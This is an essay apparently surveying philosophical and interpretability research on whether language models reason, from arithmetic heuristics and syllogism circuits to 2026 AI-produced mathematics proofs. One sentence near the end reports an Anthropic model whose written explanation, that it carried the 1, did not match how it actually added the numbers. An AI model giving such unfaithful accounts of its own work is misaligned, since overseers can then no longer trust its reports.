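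People who hold this view apply it to reasoning models too, since the hidden working is still made of predicted tokens. That is true, but rewarding correct answers also checks the model against something other than how people write. This check happens during training and covers only some subjects, so it gives little direct help to a model explaining why a car won't start.

### The word "reasoning"

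Højer (2025) argues in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* that part of the problem is how researchers use the word "reasoning". He quotes a survey that defines reasoning as thinking in a logical and systematic way, but also allows for "informal reasoning" that relies on intuition and experience. In practice, he says, researchers now use the word for written-out steps, regardless of what produced them.

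He proposes to describe a language model as a Markov kernel. This is a function, written κ, that takes a context x of limited length and returns a probability for every possible next token. What looks like logic is then a kind of stability in the function, and he defines two measures of it:

- For every change t that leaves the logic of x intact, the distance between κ(· | x) and κ(· | t(x)) is at most ε.
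- Whenever y follows from x by a given rule, κ(y | x) is at least 1 − δ.

Suppose a model reads "If it rained, the streets are wet. It rained. So the streets are" and gives "wet" a probability of 0.95. It gives "wet" only 0.80 when the first two sentences are swapped, and the other 0.15 goes to other words. The distance between the two sets of probabilities is 0.15, so ε is at least 0.15. The correct conclusion got only 0.80 after the swap, so δ is at least 0.20. Both ε and δ would be zero for a system that followed the rule perfectly.

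The second measure works less well outside such tidy examples. A valid conclusion can usually be worded in many ways, which split the probability between them, so δ can be large even when every likely continuation is correct. Højer proposes experiments on small models but reports none.

He would also replace "reasoning" with "inference", in the statistical sense of generalising from data. This might not clear up much, since philosophers use "inference" for the thing in dispute.

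### What tests of base models can show

Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, leave open whether any model reasons, but they object to the common practice of testing base models to find out. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting how a text continues, and the correct answer isn't always the most likely continuation. For example, a good textbook sometimes prints a wrong answer to explain the mistake. A base model that answers a question wrongly and then writes "The answer is incorrect because" may be accurately predicting the text of such a book.

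Right answers from base models are also poor evidence of reasoning. Researchers have found a circuit that completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a bottle to" with "Mary". The circuit suppresses the name that has already occurred twice and produces the remaining one. The same method would complete "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" with "C", which is a valid inference, but it would also complete "All A are B. All C are B. Therefore, all A are" with "C", which is invalid.

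Chan and colleagues think it becomes fair to assess a model on whether its answers are correct once developers fine-tune it to follow instructions, because its training examples then consistently show a request followed by a successful response.

Sceptics can use this argument to dismiss a base model's successes, but it applies equally to its failures. Of the 23 representative studies of reasoning in language models that Chan and colleagues list, 12 tested only base models, including all five that looked for circuits. The argument also concerns what a model's output can show, not what the network can compute. For example, being able to work out the right answer helps a model predict a textbook's explanation of a wrong one.

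### The argument from rationality

The sceptics so far deny only that models reason. Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*, deny that ChatGPT thinks at all. Gottlieb and colleagues set out their argument like this:

1. If language models think, they are rational.
2. If language models think, they are not rational.
3. So language models do not think.

A thinker counts as rational here if most of its inferences are correct. An inference is correct if its starting beliefs entail or confirm the belief it ends with.

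The second premise rests on Stoljar and Zhang's claim that a model's evidence would only be about tokens. Beliefs about which words tend to follow others don't confirm anything about who first walked on the Moon. They grant that the model's inferences might be correct if its conclusions are also about words, but object that it would then be right only about tokens. But a system that makes correct inferences about tokens is still thinking, so the argument would show, at most, that the model doesn't think about the world.

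A system whose input is text is also probably not limited to beliefs about text. People's eyes receive patterns of light, but people form beliefs about tables. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) argues that language models plausibly have mental representations according to several theories of representation, but finds the evidence inconclusive on whether these amount to beliefs.

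The claim that a thinking model would be rational is meant to be generally true, so it allows for the errors that psychologists find in people. Gottlieb and colleagues reject this premise, arguing that a bad inference is still an inference.

### Thinking by association

Gottlieb and colleagues reject that argument, but they still think that if language models think at all, they probably only associate rather than reason. In an association, a stored link makes one thought set off another, as when somebody thinks of Paris and then of France. The link itself has no meaning.

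To tell associations from inferences, they look at what can change them. Somebody who has vomited after eating lutefisk, a Scandinavian fish dish, may feel sick at the smell of it from then on. Learning that the fish had been poisoned, and that lutefisk itself was harmless, doesn't take the feeling away. Reasons don't work on associations, but two forms of conditioning do:

- Extinction weakens an association by presenting one thing repeatedly without the other. A dog that salivates at a bell because the bell used to mean food will gradually stop if the bell keeps ringing and no food comes.
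- Counterconditioning attaches an opposite value. A dog that likes to run out of the yard will stop trying if its collar gives it a shock every time.

They argue that if extinction and counterconditioning can directly change a step between thoughts, and reasons can't, then the step is probably an association. They then go through the ways people change a trained model's behaviour to see whether any involves giving it a reason.

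Developers can weaken a model's learned association by continuing its pretraining. Gottlieb and colleagues imagine a model that has read only the sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously", and so always follows "sleep" with "furiously". If its developers then train it on all of Wikipedia, where "furiously" hardly ever follows "sleep", the habit fades, which Gottlieb and colleagues classify as extinction.

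They see fine-tuning with human ratings as counterconditioning. A model that has learned from internet forums to reply "that's a stupid question" gets low scores for doing so and eventually stops. They claim only that a low score discourages the behaviour as a bad feeling would, not that it feels bad to the model.

Users can also adjust settings such as the temperature, which controls how often the program picks a less likely token. Gottlieb and colleagues compare this to an electrode that makes a person think of food whenever they do arithmetic. Such an intervention changes what happens, but it doesn't target any particular step between thoughts, so it reveals nothing about what kind of step occurred.

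Training seems to be a poor test of whether a model reasons, though. Suppose a network did apply modus ponens to any contents. Further training could still weaken the rule through many small changes to the weights, and Gottlieb and colleagues would have to call that extinction. Logic students also learn partly from marks on their exercises, and nobody concludes that their proofs are associations. Unlike the dog, students also respond to reasons, so whether a model reasons depends almost entirely on whether it can do that in conversation.

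### Giving a model a reason

Suppose a model gives Baltimore as the capital of Texas, then retracts the answer when a user points out that Baltimore isn't in Texas. The model appears to have responded to the reason the user gave.

Gottlieb and colleagues raise an even stronger objection to their own view. A model shown that 1 gives 3, 2 gives 5 and 3 gives 7 can answer that 4 gives 9. It seems to have picked up the rule y = 2x + 1 from the conversation alone. They grant that this looks like learning and not much like association.

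Gottlieb and colleagues answer that a conversation doesn't change the model's weights, which is where its beliefs would be if it has any. To act for a reason, a thinker has to believe it. (Philosophers disagree about whether the reason is the belief itself, what the person believes, or the fact that makes it true, but all three accounts require something at least as strong as belief.) So a remark in conversation can't become one of the model's beliefs, and therefore can't be the reason it changed its answer.

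They also consider whether a remark could work rationally by redirecting the model's attention. The philosopher Susanna Siegel holds that a person's attention is open to rational criticism only when a conclusion they have inferred controls it. Her example is an employer whose prejudice leads them to look at certain parts of a CV and ignore the rest. Applying her account to a model would require already knowing whether the model makes inferences.

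The argument about weights relies on too strict a standard for reasoning. A man with severe amnesia is about to go shopping when his daughter tells him that the shop is shut, so he takes off his coat. Ten minutes later he remembers none of it. He stayed at home for a reason, even though he formed no lasting belief. Gottlieb and colleagues themselves count both passing judgments and standing beliefs as thoughts. And if the reasoner is the network together with its text, the user's remark does change the reasoner for as long as the conversation lasts.

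We would also expect the weights to stay fixed if the model were making inferences. A good reason normally changes a person's conclusion without changing their rules of inference. Someone who learns that a street has a roof over it, for example, will stop concluding that last night's rain made it wet, because she is now reasoning from a new premise.

None of this proves that the model withdrew its claim about Baltimore because of the reason the user gave, since it may back down whenever a user sounds sure. A researcher could compare the relevant objection with an equally firm but irrelevant one, such as that Baltimore has a large harbour. If both work equally well, the model is responding to being contradicted, which looks much more like association. If only the relevant one works, and the model also corrects other answers that depended on the mistake, it is hard to say how its behaviour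 differs from responding to a reason. Gottlieb and colleagues conclude that conversation doesn't improve the evidence about what kind of mind a model might have, but experiments like this could improve it.

### Arguments that only redescribe the model

Millière and Buckner's redescription fallacy is the step from "it only predicts the next token" to "it doesn't reason". The same fallacy occurs with other low-level descriptions, such as "it only multiplies matrices". A chess program switches transistors on and off, but it also searches through possible moves.

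Floridi and colleagues come close to the fallacy when they infer from the way a model picks probable words that it performs no abduction. Højer also comes close to it. His definition of a Markov kernel covers any program that reads a limited amount of text and returns probabilities for the next token. Someone could write a theorem prover that gave each valid conclusion a probability of 1, and it would be a Markov kernel with ε and δ both at zero. So being a Markov kernel doesn't rule out following logical rules. Kambhampati remarked in 2024 that nothing in the models' training suggests principled reasoning, but that doesn't rule it out either.

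Stoljar and Zhang argue from what a model's beliefs would be about, so their argument isn't a simple case of the fallacy. But they seem to infer from the task the model learned that those beliefs concern only tokens, and that inference needs its own argument. Gottlieb and colleagues avoid the fallacy entirely, because they count association as real thinking and ask how it responds to different kinds of influence. Højer's two measures also avoid it if someone applies them, because a model could do well or badly on them.

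Kambhampati's experiment with disguised names is the strongest part of the sceptical case, because GPT-4 could have passed. Disguising the names should defeat a model that retrieves whole plans, so a pass would have counted against that version of his hypothesis. It should cause little trouble for a model that retrieves single steps and can fit each one to any contents. But a system that retrieves modus ponens whenever it is given premises of the right form, whatever they are about, is doing what Shea calls non-content-specific computation, and calling that retrieval would no longer deny that the system is reasoning.

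## The view that models reason by rules of thumb with limits they do not check

According to the rule-of-thumb view, much of what language models do is follow procedures that can give right answers to thousands of problems the models have never seen and wrong answers to thousands of others. On this view, models have more than stored answers but often lack a method that works for every case.

### What the view claims and predicts

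On this view, the model's steps track whether the premises support a conclusion over some range of cases, so within that range it usually draws the conclusion if they do and not otherwise. The view also holds that nothing in the model represents where that range ends.

The claim that models don't check the limits of their rules needs its own evidence, because it is possible to use a rule of thumb and also check whether it applies. A baker who tests cakes with a skewer may know that the test doesn't work for cheesecake. A model that checked its rules in this way would lose confidence, or change its method, when a rule stopped applying.

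If both claims are true, a model should do well inside the rule's range, even on problems that weren't in its training data. Outside the range, it should make the particular mistakes that the rule produces. It should give those wrong answers about the same probability as its answers inside the range, and explain them just as fluently, because nothing in the model detects the difference. Mistakes that followed no pattern would count against the view, and so would confidence that dropped as soon as a problem left the range.

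This view predicts different failures from the retrieval view. If a model follows a rule that ignores names, disguising the names in a planning problem, as Kambhampati's group did, should barely affect its performance. The model should do much worse when something the rule depends on changes, even if the new problem looks just as familiar as the old one.

Whether such steps count as reasoning depends on how reasoning is defined. They could meet Buckner's lower bound for inference, as the lioness does, but not Kambhampati's stricter standard.

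### Comparing decimals

A hypothetical system might decide which of two decimals between 0 and 1 is larger by comparing the digits after the point as whole numbers. For 0.62 and 0.45, it compares 62 with 45 and correctly picks 0.62. This rule always works when the two decimals have the same length, because the digits then count the same unit (here, hundredths). For 0.5 and 0.45, it compares 5 with 45 and wrongly picks 0.45.

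To see how bad the problem is, take every pair made of one number from 0.1 to 0.9 and one from 0.10 to 0.99. There are 9 × 90 = 810 pairs. The rule always picks the longer number, since any whole number from 10 to 99 is bigger than any from 1 to 9. With 0.1, that is right for the 89 numbers from 0.11 to 0.99. With 0.2 it is right for 79, and so on down to 9 for 0.9:

89 + 79 + 69 + 59 + 49 + 39 + 29 + 19 + 9 = 441

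The rule is right in 441 of 810 pairs, or 54%. The shorter number is larger in 360 of the other pairs, and the two numbers are equal in the remaining 9.

Now suppose that 95% of the comparisons the system meets are between decimals of equal length:

total accuracy = 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (441 ÷ 810) ≈ 0.977

An examiner who saw a score of 97.7% would probably conclude that the system understands decimals and occasionally slips. Training on the same mixture of problems would do little to change the rule, because it gives the wrong answer in only 2.3% of cases. Average confidence wouldn't reveal the problem either. If the system reported 97.7% confidence in every answer, its confidence would match its accuracy over the whole set, but it would be right barely more than half the time on decimals of unequal length.

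The general procedure is to add zeros to the end of the shorter decimal until both have the same number of digits after the point, then compare the digits as whole numbers. The second step is the rule of thumb, and the first ensures that its condition, equal length, is met. A system without the first step could still check for unequal lengths and withhold its answer when it found them.

### Rules of thumb for arithmetic

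Some of the best evidence for rules of thumb comes from simple arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined four language models: Meta's Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B, and the older Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. None had received extra training in arithmetic. The models had to answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =" in one forward pass, and each number in the prompt was a single token.

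The researchers located the parts of the network that mattered by activation patching. They ran the model on a different sum, such as "21 + 17 =", and saved what each part of the network produced. Then they ran it on "226 − 68 =", but replaced the output of one part with the saved output from the other sum. If the part matters, the model should move away from 158 and towards 38. With P for a probability before the replacement and P* for one after it, they measured

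effect = ½ × [ (P*(38) − P(38)) ÷ P(38) + (P(158) − P*(158)) ÷ P*(158) ]

For example, if the probability of 158 fell from 0.9 to 0.3 and that of 38 rose from 0.01 to 0.05, the effect would be ½ × (4 + 2) = 3. A part that plays no role in the sum would score about zero.

Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel, but very few heads mattered. Each important head copied one item, either a number or the operator, to the final position. In Llama3-8B, 6 heads were enough for addition, subtraction or division, and multiplication took 20. The answer formed in the other component of each layer, which processes one token at a time and contains thousands of units called neurons. When the researchers kept only this circuit and fixed every other component at its average output, Llama3-8B retained 96% of its performance.

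For each operation, about 200 neurons per layer (roughly 1.5%) in the later half of Llama3-8B were enough to get the sums right. Nikankin and colleagues plotted when each one became active and found that most followed recognisable rules:

- Range neurons respond when a number or the result lies within certain limits. One responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the answers in that range.
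- Remainder neurons respond when a number or the result leaves a particular remainder, for example when the result is divisible by 8.
- Digit-pattern neurons respond to particular digits in particular places, such as a result ending in 64.
- Some neurons respond when the two numbers are the same. In subtraction, such neurons can raise the score of 0.
- Some neurons used in division favour a small set of two to four unrelated results.

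Each neuron that matches a sum raises the score of the right answer a little. Suppose the range neuron just described works alongside two imaginary ones, one favouring results that end in 8 and one favouring results with a 5 in the tens place. The range contains 31 candidates, of which only 158, 168 and 178 end in 8. Of those three, only 158 has a 5 in the tens place, so together the neurons single out the exact answer even though none of them has calculated it alone.

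The researchers then switched off neurons to check that the model relied on these rules. When they switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy on the matching kind of sum fell by an average of 29 points from 95%, a bigger loss than on other sums. It didn't fall to zero, partly because every sum also relies on other types. In another test, switching off the neurons whose rules matched a particular sum lowered accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons whose rules didn't match it.

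"Arithmetic Without Algorithms" calls the mechanism a "bag of heuristics" and places it somewhere between memorising answers and following an algorithm. In Pythia, whose developers published versions saved throughout its training, the rules accumulated gradually from the earliest version that could do arithmetic, with no sign that they replaced an earlier method.

This is strong evidence that the models use rules of thumb, but weaker evidence about whether anything checks them. The researchers found the circuit using sums that the models got right, so it mainly shows how the models succeed. They also compared 50 right answers from Llama3-8B with 50 wrong ones. If the wrong answers came from gaps in the collection, those sums should have matched fewer neurons, but on average they matched more. On those sums, the neurons together gave the correct answer slightly less support. That might show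 up as a lower probability for whatever the model wrote, which would be a warning of sorts, but the comparison doesn't establish whether it does.

The classification is also loose. A neuron counted as following a rule if the rule covered at least 60% of the sums that activated it most, and people chose the types of rule by looking for patterns they could recognise. The models also read 226 as one token, whereas the method taught at school works on separate digits. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that models that read one digit at a time might work differently.

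### Multiplication one digit at a time

In *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) put a space between digits so that each became its own token. They trained Google's Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on up to 64,800 multiplications of numbers with three to five digits, and measured accuracy separately for each digit of the answer. Both models got the first and last digits right more than 95% of the time. In the middle of the longer answers, accuracy fell to about 10%, no better than guessing a digit.

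The researchers propose that the models learn shortcuts that predict one digit of the answer from a few digits of the question, starting with the shortcuts that need the fewest digits. The researchers test a shortcut by setting all the other digits of the question to zero, multiplying, and checking how often the predicted digit is right. The last digit of 27 × 38 depends only on 7 × 8 = 56, so a shortcut from two digits always works there. The first digit is harder to predict. Using only the leading digits of 93 × 47 gives 90 × 40 = 3,600, but the product is 4,371. The leading digits still narrow down the first digit of the answer a lot.

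The middle digits of the answer depend on more of the question. In 48 × 39 = 1,872, the 7 comes from 8 × 3, 4 × 9 and the carry from 8 × 9, and a shortcut that leaves out any of these is unreliable. Deng and colleagues plotted the quality of the best simple shortcuts for each digit position, and the curve had the same U shape as the models' accuracy.

The match is suggestive, but a person who makes occasional slips in long multiplication will also make more mistakes in the middle columns, where there is more to add up. So the U shape doesn't rule out a general procedure that the models carry out badly. Unlike Nikankin's group, the researchers also didn't intervene in the network to find the shortcuts.

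In another experiment, the researchers trained the models on false arithmetic. One version multiplied every product by 4, so that 13 × 10 became 520. For two-digit numbers, the models learned this about as well as real multiplication, with accuracy changing by less than 2 points. Reducing the number of possible answers made much more difference. Gemma's accuracy rose by almost 19 points when it had to give only the last digit. These results fit a learner that matches digits to digits, although a model that multiplied properly and then quadrupled the result would also do well on the false arithmetic.

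### Legal moves in Othello

In the game Othello, a player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own, then flips the trapped discs. Millière and Buckner describe Othello-GPT, a transformer that researchers trained only on lists of moves. The researchers could still read the position of the discs from its internal states. When they changed the state that represented one square, the network's next move was legal on the altered board.

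The network seemed to have worked out the structure of the game. According to Millière and Buckner, later studies suggest that it tracks the board with many separate local rules, some of which conflict, and that the combined result is usually right. The two findings are compatible, because a network can build an internal map of the board from rules of thumb and still use that map.

In Othello, local rules can even identify every legal move. A move is legal if an unbroken line of the opponent's discs separates the empty square from one of the player's own discs. An 8 × 8 board has 1,036 possible combinations of an empty square and the disc at the other end of such a line, so 1,036 local rules would be enough. A larger board would need more, but Othello-GPT only predicts moves on the 8 × 8 board. Nikankin and colleagues similarly suggest that rules of thumb could be enough to predict legal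 Othello moves reliably, but that no such rule is likely to cover every possible sum.

### A network that learned to follow assignments

The clearest evidence on the other side comes from short computer programs. In one example, the lines include k = 2, j = k, b = j and w = j, and the last line is a question about the value of w. The answer is 2, because w takes its value from j, and j from k; the line b = j is irrelevant. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a small transformer from scratch on 450,000 programs of this kind, each with 16 assignments and a question whose answer was up to four steps away.

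The network went through three stages:

| Training steps | Accuracy | What the network did |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 800 | about 12% | Gave a number, but more or less at random |
| 1,200 to 14,000 | about 56% | Mostly gave the number on the first or second line |
| 34,000 to 105,400 | rising to over 99.9% | Followed the chain of assignments |

The shortcut in the middle stage worked well because the researchers' method of generating programs tended to put the starting number of a long chain near the top. When the answer was on the first line, the network was right more than 90% of the time. It had the most trouble with one-step programs, which are the easiest for a person, because their answer could be on any line.

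To trace how a number moved through the trained network, Wu and colleagues changed the number at the start of a chain, say from 8 to 3, and copied internal states from the altered run into the original one. If a copied state carries the number, the network should now answer 3. They found that certain attention heads moved the number from line to line along the chain as it passed through the layers. One head handled both the second and third steps, so the network hadn't learned an entirely separate routine for each step.

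They also found that separate parts of the internal state held the numbers and the variable names. Swapping only the number part changed the answer as intended in 92% of cases, and swapping only the name part did so in 87%. Millière and Buckner call the mechanism a clear case of non-content-specific computation, Shea's term for steps that work the same way whatever they are about.

The trained network still uses the old shortcut, though. When the answer is on the first line, it mostly sends that number straight to the end without following the chain. The general mechanism overrides the shortcut only when the shortcut would be wrong. This is some evidence against the claim that models can't detect where their rules stop working, since the network almost never gives the first number when it shouldn't. But the network may not need to represent that limit, because the later layers might simply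 outweigh the shortcut whenever the two give different answers.

Training probably produced a general mechanism here because the shortcut failed so often. The researchers included distracting chains and balanced the number of steps to stop easy strategies from working. A network that relied on its shortcuts was wrong 44% of the time, whereas the rule for decimals in the illustration was wrong only 2.3% of the time. Training identical networks on programs that differ only in how often the shortcut fails could show when the general mechanism appears.

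The network handles any arrangement of names and numbers in programs like these, but it probably can't follow chains of every length. Wu and colleagues write that the mechanism can follow chains to any depth, but they tested only one to four steps. Each step takes about one layer and the network has 12, so it couldn't follow a 20-step chain this way in a single forward pass. In four-step programs, their tracing method also lost track of the number partway along the chain.

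### A syllogism circuit that world knowledge can override

A network trained only on small programs might be a special case. In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) looked for a general mechanism in GPT-2 Medium, an early OpenAI language model trained on ordinary text. They gave it syllogisms made of letters, such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", and compared its scores for C, the valid conclusion, and B.

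To find which parts of the network were responsible, the researchers replaced the second B with an unrelated letter, which breaks the argument. They then restored the outputs of individual parts to their values for the intact syllogism and recorded which restorations brought back the preference for C.

The early layers favour the wrong answer, B. The text has already said "All A are B", so when "all A are" appears again, the simplest continuation is B. Several attention heads then detect that B has occurred twice, and another head uses this to lower B's score. Further heads carry the result to the final position, where the correct answer, C, scores higher than B. The model did worse at the task when the researchers removed this circuit, and it could still do the task when they disabled all the other attention heads.

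The letters don't refer to anything in the world, so the model can't be getting C from general knowledge. Kim and colleagues found that the circuit also accounted for the other valid forms of syllogism on which the model scored at least 60%, and they saw similar patterns in Pythia, Llama and Qwen models.

The results were less clear-cut with real words. The premises "All pilots are people" and "All people are blond" imply that all pilots are blond, which is false. The model still needed the circuit for syllogisms like this, but other heads, which carry common knowledge, also affected the answer. Kim and colleagues describe this as partial contamination of the circuit. The contributions of individual heads became more complex in larger models, which they take as a sign of more contamination. Millière and Buckner go further, saying that knowledge elsewhere in the model can override the circuit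 when that knowledge conflicts with the premises. People, too, judge an argument partly by whether they believe its conclusion.

It is also doubtful whether the circuit follows logic even when it works undisturbed. It lowers the score of a term that has occurred twice, so it is open to Chan and colleagues' objection to the John and Mary circuit, that the same mechanism would also complete invalid syllogisms. Kim and colleagues chose valid forms for their tests, and they conclude that the mechanism isn't an abstract logical rule. It may be a rule of thumb that ignores content and works only when the syllogism is valid.

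### When many rules make a general procedure

General procedures can consist of narrow rules. To add numbers in columns, a child needs to know the sum of any two digits, with or without a carried 1. That makes 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 facts, each as limited as any neuron in the arithmetic circuit. But a child who applies them column by column, carrying when necessary, can add numbers of any length.

The child's method is general because it uses the same 200 facts in every column. The neurons that Nikankin's group found all contribute to the whole answer at once, and a neuron that favours results between 150 and 180 does not help with a sum in the millions. Adding neurons would extend the range, but there would still be a limit. The network that follows assignments comes closer to the child's method, because one of its heads does the same job at two steps.

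No experiment could count against the claim that models combine many simple rules, because any computation can be described that way, including a pocket calculator's, whose circuits are made of simple switches. The rule-of-thumb view becomes testable when its proponents also predict where the rules will fail and that the model will give no sign of the failure.

A model can also reuse narrow rules through a chain of thought, by writing down an intermediate result and applying the same rule again. Deng and colleagues trained models to write out multiplications by different methods. Accuracy was 73% without written steps, 86% with standard long multiplication (three steps), 91% with repeated addition (three steps), and 98% with Egyptian multiplication, which works by doubling (eight steps).

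They explain the differences by how uncertain each step is, which they measure as entropy:

H = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c)

Here c is a possible digit in the answer, p(c) is how often it occurs, and the sum runs over all possible digits. If all ten digits are equally likely, H is about 3.3 bits. Summed over all the digits a model has to produce, H was 11.1 bits when the model gave the whole product at once, but averaged 3.2 bits per step with the Egyptian method. The ranking is what one would expect if the models have rules that are reliable for easy steps and unreliable for hard ones, because breaking the problem up keeps each step within the range where a rule works.

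A model can also have a sound method and not use it. If a shortcut gives an answer straight away, nothing forces the model to write out the longer method. The model needs some way to detect when the shortcut isn't good enough, and producing a chain of thought doesn't guarantee that it has one.

### What small and older models can show

All of these experiments used models that are small or old by present standards, and none used a reasoning model. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and the network that follows assignments has only 37.8 million weights.

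The assignments experiment showed that a small transformer can learn to track variables without any built-in mechanism for it, which many critics of neural networks had doubted. It can't show that a model trained on ordinary text does the same. For evidence that such models do, Wu and colleagues cite studies of larger models. One found a small group of components in LLaMA-13B that retrieves the values of variables in several arithmetic tasks. Another found that the larger Pythia and LLaMA models attach a kind of internal label to things and their attributes, and that researchers could transfer these labels from one task to another.

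Finding rules of thumb in a small model doesn't show that a bigger one uses them either, but the arithmetic study did compare sizes. In Llama3-70B, the researchers found the same kind of mechanism as in Llama3-8B, although the larger model's accuracy at multiplication was 99% instead of 84%. So a better score can come from a better collection of rules, and progress on a test doesn't show that a model has switched to a general procedure. (Size didn't always help. At division, the larger model did worse, with 73% against 92%.)

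The extra training that reasoning models receive could teach them to use shortcuts only for small steps, or to check the answers that shortcuts produce. It could also leave the shortcuts unchanged wherever the training problems rarely make them fail. Experiments on sums that a model must answer in a single forward pass can't distinguish these possibilities.

Researchers may also be finding rules of thumb partly because they are easier to detect than other methods. A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 shows up clearly on a graph, while a procedure spread across many layers might not. But shortcuts still appear in newer models. Researchers at Anthropic later found one of the company's models adding two numbers partly by estimating the size of the answer, though its written explanation was that it had carried the 1.

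## The view that current models reason in the full sense

People who think that current models reason in the full sense rely mostly on results such as a model settling a geometry problem that had been open for 80 years. Shortcuts for adding three-digit numbers seem a poor explanation of how it did that. Some philosophers start from the more ordinary fact that models answer questions.

### The unit distance proof

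Put n points on a flat surface. How many pairs of them can be exactly one unit apart? The mathematician Paul Erdős asked this in 1946. A row of evenly spaced points gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős found that a rescaled grid does better:

number of pairs = n^(1 + C ÷ log log n), where C is a constant

The extra part of the exponent shrinks towards zero because log log n grows without limit, though extremely slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better than this, and for decades most mathematicians agreed with him.

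On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, the proof constructs arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, for some fixed δ > 0. The proof gave no value for δ, but Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, showed that 0.014 works. The improvement appears only when n is far larger than anyone could draw. For a million points, n^1.014 is about 1.2 pairs per point, fewer than on a square grid. For 10^100 points it is about 25 pairs per point, and since the exponent never shrinks, the new arrangements eventually have more pairs than the old ones, by a margin that grows without limit. The exact maximum is still unknown.

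Erdős's grid can be understood through the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems, whose symmetries can produce many more differences of length one. Specialists in algebraic number theory already knew the tools it used to show that such systems exist, but they were surprised that these tools applied to points in a plane.

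Mathematicians outside OpenAI checked the proof and wrote a companion paper to explain it. One of them, Fields Medalist Tim Gowers, called the result "a milestone in AI mathematics". Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem* (2026) quotes Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, who wrote that it was the first autonomously produced AI result that he found exciting in itself. According to OpenAI, the model was general-purpose and had no special training in mathematics and no added software to search through proof strategies.

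Outsiders can check every line of the proof, but they can't see the text the model wrote while looking for it. OpenAI released only a "rewritten summary" of that text, which two human experts produced with the help of Codex, another OpenAI model. Bubeck nevertheless told Quanta Magazine that OpenAI had released the chain of thought and that anyone could look at it.

### Later results and test scores

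OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a more famous result in September. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years mathematicians had wanted to know whether a flow that starts smoothly can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. The proof shows that it can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The prize rules accept a proof of this version of the problem.

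About 10,000 agents worked in parallel on the successful attempt. Each was a copy of a model that could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message other agents. OpenAI staff asked some groups to prove that flows stay smooth and others to prove the opposite. When the agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, staff moved more of them onto Navier–Stokes, and later passed the most useful ideas between groups. If this system counts as a single reasoner, that reasoner included thousands of agents, their 2.7 million messages and the staff who decided which leads to follow.

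The independence of this result is also harder to judge. OpenAI started the project after hearing a rumour that it later traced to Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had solved a different version of the problem, one without viscosity. The company says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, and that the proofs differ significantly. But it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery*, Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on the Codex sessions that held the pair's drafts, and says he got no clear answer.

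On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model. Many come with computer-checked proofs. The company says the others could contain errors, as The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports. It would be premature to count all 722 as results.

Scores on hard tests have risen just as fast. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems from the institute Epoch AI, with answers that a program can check. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score was about 5% in July 2025 and that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current leading model, scored 97.6% on a corrected version of the set. But in a run with a fixed budget on the open problems in FrontierMath Erdős, the score was 2 out of 68, though no mathematician had solved any of them.

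ARC-AGI-3 is closer to a test of learning a new game, in which the player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal from experience. People can solve all the games, but the best model scored below 1% when the test came out in March 2026. In September, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published results for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long game.

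One could say that the standard software hid an ability the model already had, as a ban on pen and paper would hide a student's, or that the ability belongs partly to OpenAI's software. Both descriptions fit the two numbers, so anyone who claims that "the model" solves these games should specify which system they mean.

### Bubeck's case

Bubeck concludes from results like these that the models reason as people do. The Decoder reports that he sees them moving from recombining what is known to producing new mathematics. He counts more than ten new solutions from OpenAI's models that deserve publication in journals. An earlier post of his misled many readers into thinking that the company already had new proofs, so it helps that outsiders have now checked some of the solutions.

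He calls the results of Apple's 2025 puzzle study, which point the other way, "wrong" and says that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem it exposed. He is right that a failure in an old model proves nothing about a new one, and every researcher Quanta Magazine interviewed accepted that findings from small, open models may not carry over to the best commercial ones. But he also said it would be interesting to revisit the Apple results, which suggests the matter was still open. Because companies keep the workings of their best models secret, outsiders can't test his claim about how those models reason.

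The proofs are better evidence that the model reasons than that it reasons like a person, since a system could reason without doing it as people do. In the 1990s a computer beat Garry Kasparov at chess by brute-force search, and its moves were not evidence that it thought like a grandmaster. To show that a model reasons like a person, Bubeck would need evidence about the process, and the best such evidence is the text that OpenAI has kept private.

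### Right answers, wrong reasons and the use of checkers

Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute worries that models can be right for the wrong reasons. Research from her institute found models doing well on visual puzzles by using surface shortcuts.

This objection is stronger against test scores than against proofs. A FrontierMath problem asks for a final answer, and a model could reach it by guessing a pattern from small cases without being able to show that the pattern holds. A complete proof has to give sufficient reasons for its conclusion. OpenAI makes this point in calling mathematics a clear test of reasoning, since a long argument works only if it holds together from beginning to end.

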